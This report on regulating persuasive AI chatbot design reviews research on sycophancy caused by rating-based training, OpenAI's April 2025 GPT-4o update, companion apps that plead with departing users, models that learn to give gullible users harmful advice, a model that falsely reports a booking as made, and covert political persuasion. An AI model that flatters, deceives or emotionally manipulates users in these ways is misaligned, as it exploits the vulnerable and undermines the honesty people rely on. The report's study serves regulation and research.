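# Regulating Persuasive and Engagement-Driven Design in AI Chatbots

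## What persuasive chatbot design is

Persuasive design in an AI chatbot means any feature or trained behaviour that the company intends to change, or could foresee changing, what users believe, feel, buy or do. A chatbot is software that converses in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which developers train on very large collections of text and then adjust until people like the answers. Much of the worry concerns engagement optimisation, which means designing or training a product to raise measures of use such as session length, return visits or positive ratings. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS), reports that 16 US states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, from almost 100 bills introduced that year.

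Companion chatbots offer an ongoing, human-like social or emotional relationship, though each law defines the category differently. In an invented example of what the laws address, a woman has been talking to one for an hour when she types "I have to go". The chatbot replies that it gets lonely when she leaves and was just about to tell her something, and it asks her to please stay a little longer. She stays another twenty minutes.

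It isn't obvious what, if anything, is wrong with this. She lost no money, knew she was talking to software, and could have closed the app. A friend might have said the same thing, but a friend who begs for twenty minutes also gives up twenty minutes, while a company can send the same plea to a million people at once and profit from each one who stays. The company also has no good grounds for telling her that the software is lonely. Real chatbots give replies like this too. JCOTS lists guilt-inducing answers to goodbyes among the design features that researchers associate with emotional dependence, which is reliance on a chatbot for support that the user finds hard to reduce or that displaces other relationships.

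### Three layers of influence

The plea could have come from three different places in the product, and a regulator would need different evidence for each.

The outermost layer is the interface, which includes notifications, daily streaks, points, paywalls, avatar outfits to unlock, and a bright button to continue beside a faint one to leave. A chatbot's plea for the user to stay also belongs to this layer if it is a canned message sent whenever someone says goodbye. An inspector can document most of this layer by spending time using the app on a phone.

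A chatbot's persona, and the memory that keeps it consistent, underlie what the chatbot says. Designers give the chatbot a name and a manner, and let it talk about its feelings in the first person. They may also store what the user said last month so that the next conversation continues from the last one. If the chatbot pleads with the user to stay, it could be following a written instruction to play an affectionate character who hates being alone. That instruction is stored on the company's servers, where an investigator with legal powers could find it.

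The deepest layer is the model's training. A chatbot may plead without any script or instruction because its developers rewarded certain answers during training, and pleading was among those that scored well. This layer is the hardest of the three to prove because the behavior shows up as a tendency across many conversations and can't be read from a screen or a file. JCOTS points out that a design feature can cause harm without the developer intending it, which is most likely at this layer.

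The layers also appear across product categories. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have personas and training histories too, even if no one markets them as friends.

### How training on ratings rewards agreement

The best-understood example of persuasive behaviour learned in training is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. The usual explanation traces it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard late stage of training.

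To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers have people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. They then use these choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. In the most common version, the chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, so a bigger gap in scores means people are more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

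Chatbots learn flattery from the preferences of human raters. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a study by Sharma and colleagues (2024), which analysed a human preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how training acts on that bias. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is how strongly training favours high scores. Any trait that is over-represented among the high-scoring answers therefore becomes more common.

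A mild bias among raters can make agreeing with false beliefs the model's usual behaviour. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that before this stage the model goes along with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and that raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction 55 times in 100. The gap in scores is then about 0.2. If all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections another, the model ends up agreeing 34% of the time at $\beta=1$, 54% at $\beta=5$ and 76% at $\beta=10$.

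The effect depends heavily on how often the model agreed to begin with. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, the same bias at $\beta=5$ would bring that to just under 3%. Shapira and colleagues show more generally that the effect nearly disappears where the original model is confident regardless of the user's view. Sycophancy should therefore grow most on questions where the model was uncertain, which probably include many requests for personal advice. In their computational experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also derive a penalty on agreement to subtract from the reward, which a developer who knows about the problem could try.

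Companies can get feedback from paid raters or, for free, from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of training on user feedback. The researchers took a small model that had already been through safety training, let it talk to simulated users, and trained it over several rounds on the simulated ratings. In one setting, the users wanted encouragement for things like drug use or theft, and the model learned to give it. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

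In a follow-up experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy-like setting were susceptible, with hints of gullibility or dependence in their background descriptions. The model learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed few problems. Adding safety data during training did little. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations helped more but sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

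These were simulated people, and the paper calls one of its set-ups unrealistic, so we can't infer from the experiment how often this happens in commercial products. The experiment does show that the mechanism works and that averaging over all users can hide it. The mechanism doesn't depend on thumbs-up ratings, either. If training rewarded minutes of use instead, pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye could score highly.

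### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial example came five months after that paper. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Many people found the new version's praise and agreement absurd, and some of its replies were more troubling. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

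By Sunday, OpenAI's staff realized something had gone wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, briefly explained that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail. The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in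 check.

The two accounts don't fully agree. The earlier one describes thumbs data as a normal part of how OpenAI shapes its models, while the later one presents the reward based on that data as new. OpenAI may have previously used the data in some other way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, also believed the reward was new and thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

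The second account best explains why nobody stopped the release. OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically. A trial on a small share of real users also went well, but such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training had used much the same kind of signal, so a model that had learned to please users would be expected to pass. The one warning came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

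This is OpenAI's own early assessment, including its belief that the thumbs signal was an important cause. Still, the document is unusually frank, and it raises a problem for lawmakers. According to OpenAI, nobody intended to make the model flatter users, so a rule that applies only when a company intends to manipulate would not have covered the episode. A rule about foreseeable effects might have, since OpenAI says its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

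### Persuasion, deception, coercion, manipulation

Persuasion through reasons is a legitimate form of influence. A chatbot that tells a user why stopping his blood-pressure tablets is dangerous, and where to check, is trying to change what he does, but he can weigh its reasons and reject them. Deception works by causing a false belief, as when the booking assistant in the experiment by Williams and colleagues reported a reservation that didn't exist. Coercion works by threat. If a companion app told a user it would erase two years of shared memories unless she upgraded tonight, she would have no acceptable way to refuse.

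Manipulation is harder to define. Roughly, it is influence that works by exploiting a vulnerability, such as guilt, loneliness or the fear of missing out, instead of offering a reason. A chatbot's plea for the user to stay when they say goodbye is the obvious candidate.

Whether a chatbot's plea for a user to stay counts as manipulation depends on the definition, which is disputed. If manipulation has to be hidden, the plea may not count, because the user can see how it works on her. If the influence only has to bypass her judgement, the plea probably counts, but so might a doctor's frightening photograph of a smoker's lung, which most people would defend, and emotions are sometimes reasons. If the influence has to leave her worse off, the plea may not count when she is lonely, since twenty extra minutes of company may be the best part of her day. And if manipulation requires a manipulator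 with a purpose, there may be none behind a plea that emerged from training.

The plea can also be deceptive. "I get lonely" is false if she takes it as a report about the software, but harmless if she takes it as a line in a story she is enjoying. Many users plausibly do some of both. Sycophancy raises a similar problem, since the flattered user often gets what he asked for.

### What companies gain, and what they risk

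Subscriptions, advertising and the need for investment influence these design choices in different ways. A flat monthly subscription rewards renewal, and attached users renew. It doesn't reward extra time in itself, because the company pays for the computing power behind every answer. Advertising rewards time and personal detail more directly, and OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would bring advertisements to ChatGPT's free tier. Companies that need to raise enormous sums from investors also value growth in use, apart from the revenue it brings.

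In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, Goutbeek (2026) argues that attachment makes a chatbot hard to leave, much as a circle of friends makes a social network hard to leave. He gives two examples. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, users reacted as if they had lost a partner until the company reversed course. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, users who had bonded with the old one protested, and OpenAI restored it within days. He also reports that the average user of Character.AI, another companion service, spends 93 minutes a day on it, nearly eight times the length of an average ChatGPT session, though this overstates the gap by comparing a daily total with a single session.

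But the company also has an interest in keeping its users' trust. A chatbot that calls every business plan brilliant is useless for judging them, and people who pay for help at work will notice. OpenAI withdrew its April update within days and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight in future. The need to keep users' trust seems to protect people best when the flattery is clumsy enough to annoy them. The later campaign to bring GPT-4o back suggests that a well-liked companion can also satisfy users over the long term, whether or not it is good for them.

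### How many people use chatbots, and for company

By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophancy episode. That figure had passed one billion by July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). In December it was about 1.2 billion, and roughly one in twelve of those users paid (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). The number of people is probably somewhat lower, because someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026).

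The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. One in ten used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). JCOTS gives 14% for the two uses together, which appears to be a simple sum and would double-count anyone who does both. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

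British figures are higher. JCOTS cites a finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute that around a third of respondents had used AI for emotional support in the past year. Only 5% of those users turned to a product sold as a companion. Most of the others used general-purpose chatbots, so a law that covers only "companion" products will miss most of this use unless it defines them by what they do.

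*What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a June 2026 YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds, 16% regularly used AI companions, though most such services bar children under 13. Among young companion users, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% of those who used general-purpose tools. Galissaire warns against reading this as addiction, and feeling that one has stayed too long is weak evidence of harm.

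### The legal tools

Lawmakers have several kinds of rule to work with.

- Bans on deception and manipulation, in consumer law and in the EU's AI Act, forbid practices that mislead people or distort their choices.
- Rules against dark patterns cover interfaces that trick or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make, and newer rules on addictive design extend to features that foreseeably encourage compulsive use.
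- Disclosure rules require a chatbot to tell users that it is software, and sometimes to suggest a break.
- Limits on simulated friendship restrict the relationship itself, as in the EU's proposed KIDS Act, which would bar designs likely to make users emotionally dependent.
- Advertising rules govern what a chatbot may sell in conversation and how it must label the pitch.
- Rules on elections and political advertising bear on chatbots that shift voters' opinions.
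- A duty of care obliges a company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to users, and a duty of loyalty forbids it to put its own interests ahead of those of the user who trusts it.

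## What experiments show about manipulation and dependence

A chatbot's plea to stay keeps people talking, though in experiments usually for only about a minute longer. Researchers can test a plea well because they can change one message and leave the rest of the conversation the same. Loneliness and emotional dependence are much harder to study because they build up over months and people choose for themselves how much to use companion chatbots.

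### Pleas at the moment of goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of chats, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations. An app can therefore often detect when a user is about to leave, especially a highly engaged one.

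The researchers then audited six popular companion apps, using GPT-4o to play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app. Two of them read the replies, defined six categories of manipulation and sorted the replies into them, agreeing almost every time. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies expressed hurt, hinted at something the user would miss, pressed for an answer, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back.

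On average, 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps used at least one of these tactics, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never used them, so a companion app can evidently respond to a goodbye without them. The audit used real apps but not real farewells, although the paper's abstract describes the farewells as real. It dates from before the summer of 2025 and can't show whether the pleas came from a script, a persona or the model's training.

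To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the experiment, send a farewell, and receive one of six replies at random. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies (with a slightly different neutral version) and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The averages from both experiments follow.

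| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

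All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. De Freitas and colleagues report that people sent up to 14 times more messages, but the control group sent only about one message for every four people. The most effective reply, the hint, kept people for about 80 extra seconds. The invented companion that begs its user to stay combines a hint with a show of loneliness. Judging by these results, the hint would account for most of the effect. The experiment allowed at most ten extra minutes, so it couldn't measure how often people stay for twenty.

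People don't seem to have enjoyed the extra time. In questionnaires afterwards, enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. Curiosity explained why they stayed after the hint, and anger was associated with sending more messages but not with staying longer. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the user said again that they were leaving. Many were polite, and some reassured the chatbot. This evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about time, because the researchers randomised the replies but not people's feelings, and asked about feelings only after the chat.

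Another experiment with 1,160 people found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The hint doesn't seem to require much of a bond between user and chatbot, so a general-purpose chatbot could probably use it too.

Needy and threatening replies made people want to leave the app for good. The cliffhanger hint didn't, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. If real customers react the same way, competition would give companies a reason to drop the needy and threatening replies but keep the hint. However, the participants were judging a fictional company from one exchange, not deciding whether to quit an app they used.

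### Why people prefer advice that flatters them

Bad advice about a quarrel could end a friendship. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people take their quarrels to a chatbot that agrees with them.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, yet the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. According to their preprint of the same title (2025), they ran these tests between March and August 2025. The rates therefore describe models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, and newer models may do better or worse.

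Three experiments with 2,405 US participants then tested the effect on people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the rest got one instructed to treat it as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

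After the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for making amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

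People nevertheless liked the flattering advice better. They rated its quality 9% to 15% higher, trusted it more and, in two of the experiments, rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people value the belief that they are decent, and that flattery lets them hold it without having to change. Participants also failed to recognise the flattery. Many called the flattering chatbot objective, fair or honest, and the preprint reports that such descriptions were about equally common in both groups. In one experiment, flattery influenced people more when they saw the adviser as objective.

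Replies in a machine-like tone influenced people's judgement of the dispute as much as replies in a warm one. Participants who were told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who were told it came from a person, but were just as easily swayed. An analysis of the replies found that the flattering ones were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. That could explain why readers felt less need to apologise, although the researchers didn't test it separately.

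The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral adviser for comparison, because participants tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. The experiments therefore measure the difference between the effects of flattering and critical advice, and some of that difference may come from the critical advice persuading people to make apologies they didn't owe. This matters most for the live conversations, where the researchers deliberately sought ambiguous conflicts and nobody knew who had been at fault. If a participant had done nothing wrong and the chatbot told them so, that was good advice. It's easier to say that the flattering advice was worse in the imagined disputes, if one accepts a Reddit forum's verdict on them.

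The study also didn't follow participants after the session. It shows that one conversation can change what people say they intend to do, but not whether they later apologised or whether a hundred such conversations would have a worse effect.

### Models that learn whom to flatter

If people reward flattery, a company that trains a chatbot on their ratings may teach it to target particular users as well as to be generally agreeable. In a 2024 experiment by Williams and colleagues, models learned to single out the few simulated users who would reward bad advice.

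The training rewarded whatever answers users approved of. Suppose that 98 users in 100 want sound advice about drugs and two want encouragement to use them. A model that treats all of them the same way loses approval from one group or the other. It scores highest if it can tell the groups apart and give each the answer it wants, so training pushes the model towards doing this, whether or not anyone at the company has thought about vulnerable users.

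The trained model gave acceptable advice to a user described as independent and harmful advice to a nearly identical user described as easily led. It still learned to target people when the descriptions didn't say outright that they were gullible. Harmful behaviour also emerged in a second family of models, including one about three times the size of the original. When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it answered, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, so an investigator reading that reasoning would usually have found no admission of bad intent.

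Williams and colleagues used simulated users in their 2024 study, which was its main weakness, but evidence from real people now fills some of that gap. They cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, which used human raters and found that training on their judgements could teach a model to make wrong answers convincing. OpenAI believed that a reward based on users' clicks had helped make its April 2025 update to GPT-4o sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues showed that real people give better ratings to an adviser that flatters them.

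None of this later work tests the targeting. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that a company might not need it, since flattery changed people's judgements across demographic groups and personality types. Most users would reward a model for taking their side in a quarrel. Targeting probably matters more for behaviour that most users would punish, such as encouraging someone to steal or take drugs. The evidence on that behaviour still comes from simulation.

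### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Experiments on loneliness and dependence need to run for longer. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

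The differences between the groups were small, and several were the opposite of what critics of human-like chatbots might expect. People who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed, and those who used the engaging voice were the least dependent. People given personal topics ended the month a little lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything. The regression coefficients for these differences were between 0.03 and 0.11, for outcomes scored from 1 to 4 or 1 to 5.

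Random assignment would normally let us read such differences as effects of the design, but this analysis adjusts for how long people talked, which the design itself changed. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed. The advantages of voice also faded among heavier users. Heavier users of the neutral voice socialised less with other people, and showed more signs of compulsive use, than heavier users of text. So the trial gives little support to the idea that a more human manner is harmful in itself, but it doesn't show that every human-like feature is harmless. With the engaging voice, the chatbot was more likely than with text to ignore signs that a user was uncomfortable or needed space.

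In the result most relevant to engagement optimisation, Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people. This is a correlation, because nobody was assigned to talk for longer. The analysis took account of how lonely people were at the start, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that people who were already lonelier talked to the chatbot more. But an event during the month, such as a breakup, could have made someone both lonelier and more talkative.

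On average, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could have caused either change. Most participants had never used a companion app, and their average score for emotional dependence after the first week was only 1.45 on a scale of 1 to 5. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who are already attached to a companion. Four of the study's eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

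### Evidence that companions help

Companions can also make people feel better. The three researchers who studied the pleas had earlier published *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) with Stefano Puntoni. In part of that work, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. According to De Freitas and colleagues, the research found that companions relieve loneliness because people feel heard. A product could easily relieve loneliness and also use such pleas.

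*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a longer trial in which researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. These results count against claims that companions are inherently addictive and claims that they cure loneliness. With so few people, though, the trial could easily have missed a small effect or a large effect on a few participants.

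An average can also hide differences between users. In the same trial, people who wanted social connection were more likely to see the chatbot as human-like, and those who saw it that way reported a larger influence on their dealings with other people. The researchers didn't assign participants to see the chatbot as human-like, so this finding suggests who might be affected but doesn't measure the effect of human-like design.

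*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make its relationship-seeking behaviour stronger with some participants than with others. They compared the results with those of 1,506 people who had only one conversation in the month, and found that the effects depended on both the strength of the behaviour and the amount of exposure. Because the trial varied the chatbot's design, it is more useful to a lawmaker who wants to limit simulated affection than a comparison of people who use companion chatbots with people who don't.

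Users often speak warmly of AI companions. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) reviews research in which users value companions because they are reliable and affirming, and because confiding in them carries none of the social risk of confiding in a person. Many turn to them during stress, after a loss, or when they have few people to talk to. Fraser and colleagues conclude that companions often add to human relationships rather than replace them, and that loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use. Users typically know they are talking to software and still find the conversations meaningful.

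These accounts deserve weight, since users know best whether a conversation comforted them. They are less reliable about what would have happened without it. Someone who says a companion got her through a divorce can't know whether she would otherwise have called her sister. Studies of current users also tend to miss people who tried a companion, got nothing from it and left.

### A year on Character.AI

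Long-term evidence is only starting to appear. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users in the United States, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They asked how much the chatbots were part of users' daily lives, how much users turned to them for company and how much users confided in them. They also measured well-being and, in the second survey, asked how much time users spent with others in person.

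People who used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to be using them a year later, and to be confiding in them and using them for company. Among the 331 people who were still users, the number who described some kind of companionship rose from 173 to 217, including some who had originally come for something else. But 108 of the 439 people had stopped using the chatbots altogether, which is inconsistent with the idea that almost nobody can stop.

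Heavier use in the first survey had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, although the paper's title says that sustained companionship "predicts" lower well-being. The link was only indirect. Early use predicted later use, and later use was associated with lower well-being. Multiplying these two associations implies that someone one standard deviation above average in early use would score about 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being through this indirect effect, depending on the measure of use.

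Zhang and colleagues think this is because chatbots replace time with other people. Heavier users in the second survey did spend less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. After the researchers accounted for that time, the remaining link between use and well-being was not statistically significant. But all three measurements came from the same survey, and the figures would look much the same if people whose friends had moved away felt worse and turned to chatbots as a result.

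The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. The heaviest users and people with higher well-being were both less likely to return. The researchers used a standard statistical correction, but it can't fully make up for the missing participants. They also had no access to the company's records, so they couldn't tell whether product changes during the year had affected the results.

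The results of the one-week and one-year studies may differ because companions soothe people at first and isolate them later, or because the studies used different methods. The short studies are mostly experiments, while the year-long study is a survey. To settle the question, researchers would need to assign people to different versions of a companion, or to none, and follow them for a year or more.

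The most serious claims, about suicides and delusions after long conversations with chatbots, rest on individual cases. Fraser and colleagues say these cases don't establish that companion chatbots generally cause such outcomes, but they think the cases reveal plausible ways for serious harm to happen, because certain features recur: emotionally intense conversations, a chatbot that reinforces delusional or harmful beliefs, and no effective interruption or referral to a person who could help. Nobody has a reliable count of such cases, partly because coroners and doctors rarely record whether someone had been talking to a chatbot.

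## Chatbots and political opinion: the evidence and the rules

Political persuasion is easier to study than loneliness, because researchers can ask people what they think of a policy before and after a ten-minute argument with a chatbot. In such trials, chatbots shift opinions more than campaign advertising usually does. The effect appears to be much smaller in everyday use, because most people seldom talk to chatbots about politics.

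### What happens when a chatbot argues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

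On average, the persuasive conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved it by almost 12. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift.

The researchers also compared possible sources of this persuasiveness. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring the arguments to what the model knew about a person added less than half a point. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen replies would be most persuasive. With its help, a model small enough to run on a laptop was as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. A campaign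 or a foreign government could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without any large AI company's cooperation.

Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters during real election campaigns. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that backed either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president in 2024. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. The chatbots had more effect on a candidate's opponents than on supporters. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters just over two points towards Trump.

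The shifts averaged about ten points in Canada and Poland before their 2025 elections, and also reached ten points or more in a Massachusetts experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs. Americans had probably formed firmer views of Harris and Trump than of psychedelics. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. The measures aren't equivalent, since someone can rate a candidate three points higher and still vote against them.

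### Why the persuasive models were less accurate

In the British experiments, models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. With this instruction they moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told simply to be persuasive. They moved it less still when told to appeal to the person's moral values. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

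Chatbots that made more claims also made more errors. The researchers' automated fact-checker, which they validated against professionals, rated 81% of all claims accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by about 16 points, or 26 among people who started out opposed, and that around 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

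When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the evidence doesn't show that these models persuaded people by lying. David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, told Science News that lies aren't more compelling than truth. The false claims may appear because a model that has to supply 25 facts runs out of good ones. Among models given the same later training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so developers don't always have to choose between persuasiveness and accuracy.

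Lin and colleagues found that, across countries and models, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, even though they were instructed to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai think this reflects imbalances in the information the models contain.

### Tougher opponents and longer follow-ups

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for cash prizes, but the models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more. The models wrote almost 300 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a model to human-length messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

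Readers were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when a larger share of the claims in the conversation were false (a correlation of 0.05).

The researchers contacted participants again after a median of ten months. Among those who replied, the effect of one 14-minute chat with a model had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Even a 1.9-point effect is surprising so long after a single chat.

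Chatbots can also influence what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than ten percentage points. The effects on attitudes didn't predict the effects on actions, so a trial that measures only opinions is weak evidence about turnout or donations.

Some of this influence may be welcome. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. Those who used a nonpartisan chatbot reported stronger intentions to vote and warmer feelings towards the other party's supporters. A law banning any chatbot that affects voting behaviour would also ban this one.

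### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all the persuasion trials described so far, researchers arranged the political conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered US voters to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally.

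Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. The researchers gave another group a single open argument about basic income at the end, and it moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. These shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points in a vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. The 1-point estimate has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on votes could be zero.

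Part of the difference arose because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, it mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw a mention. But the mentions were also weak. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings saw more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open argument.

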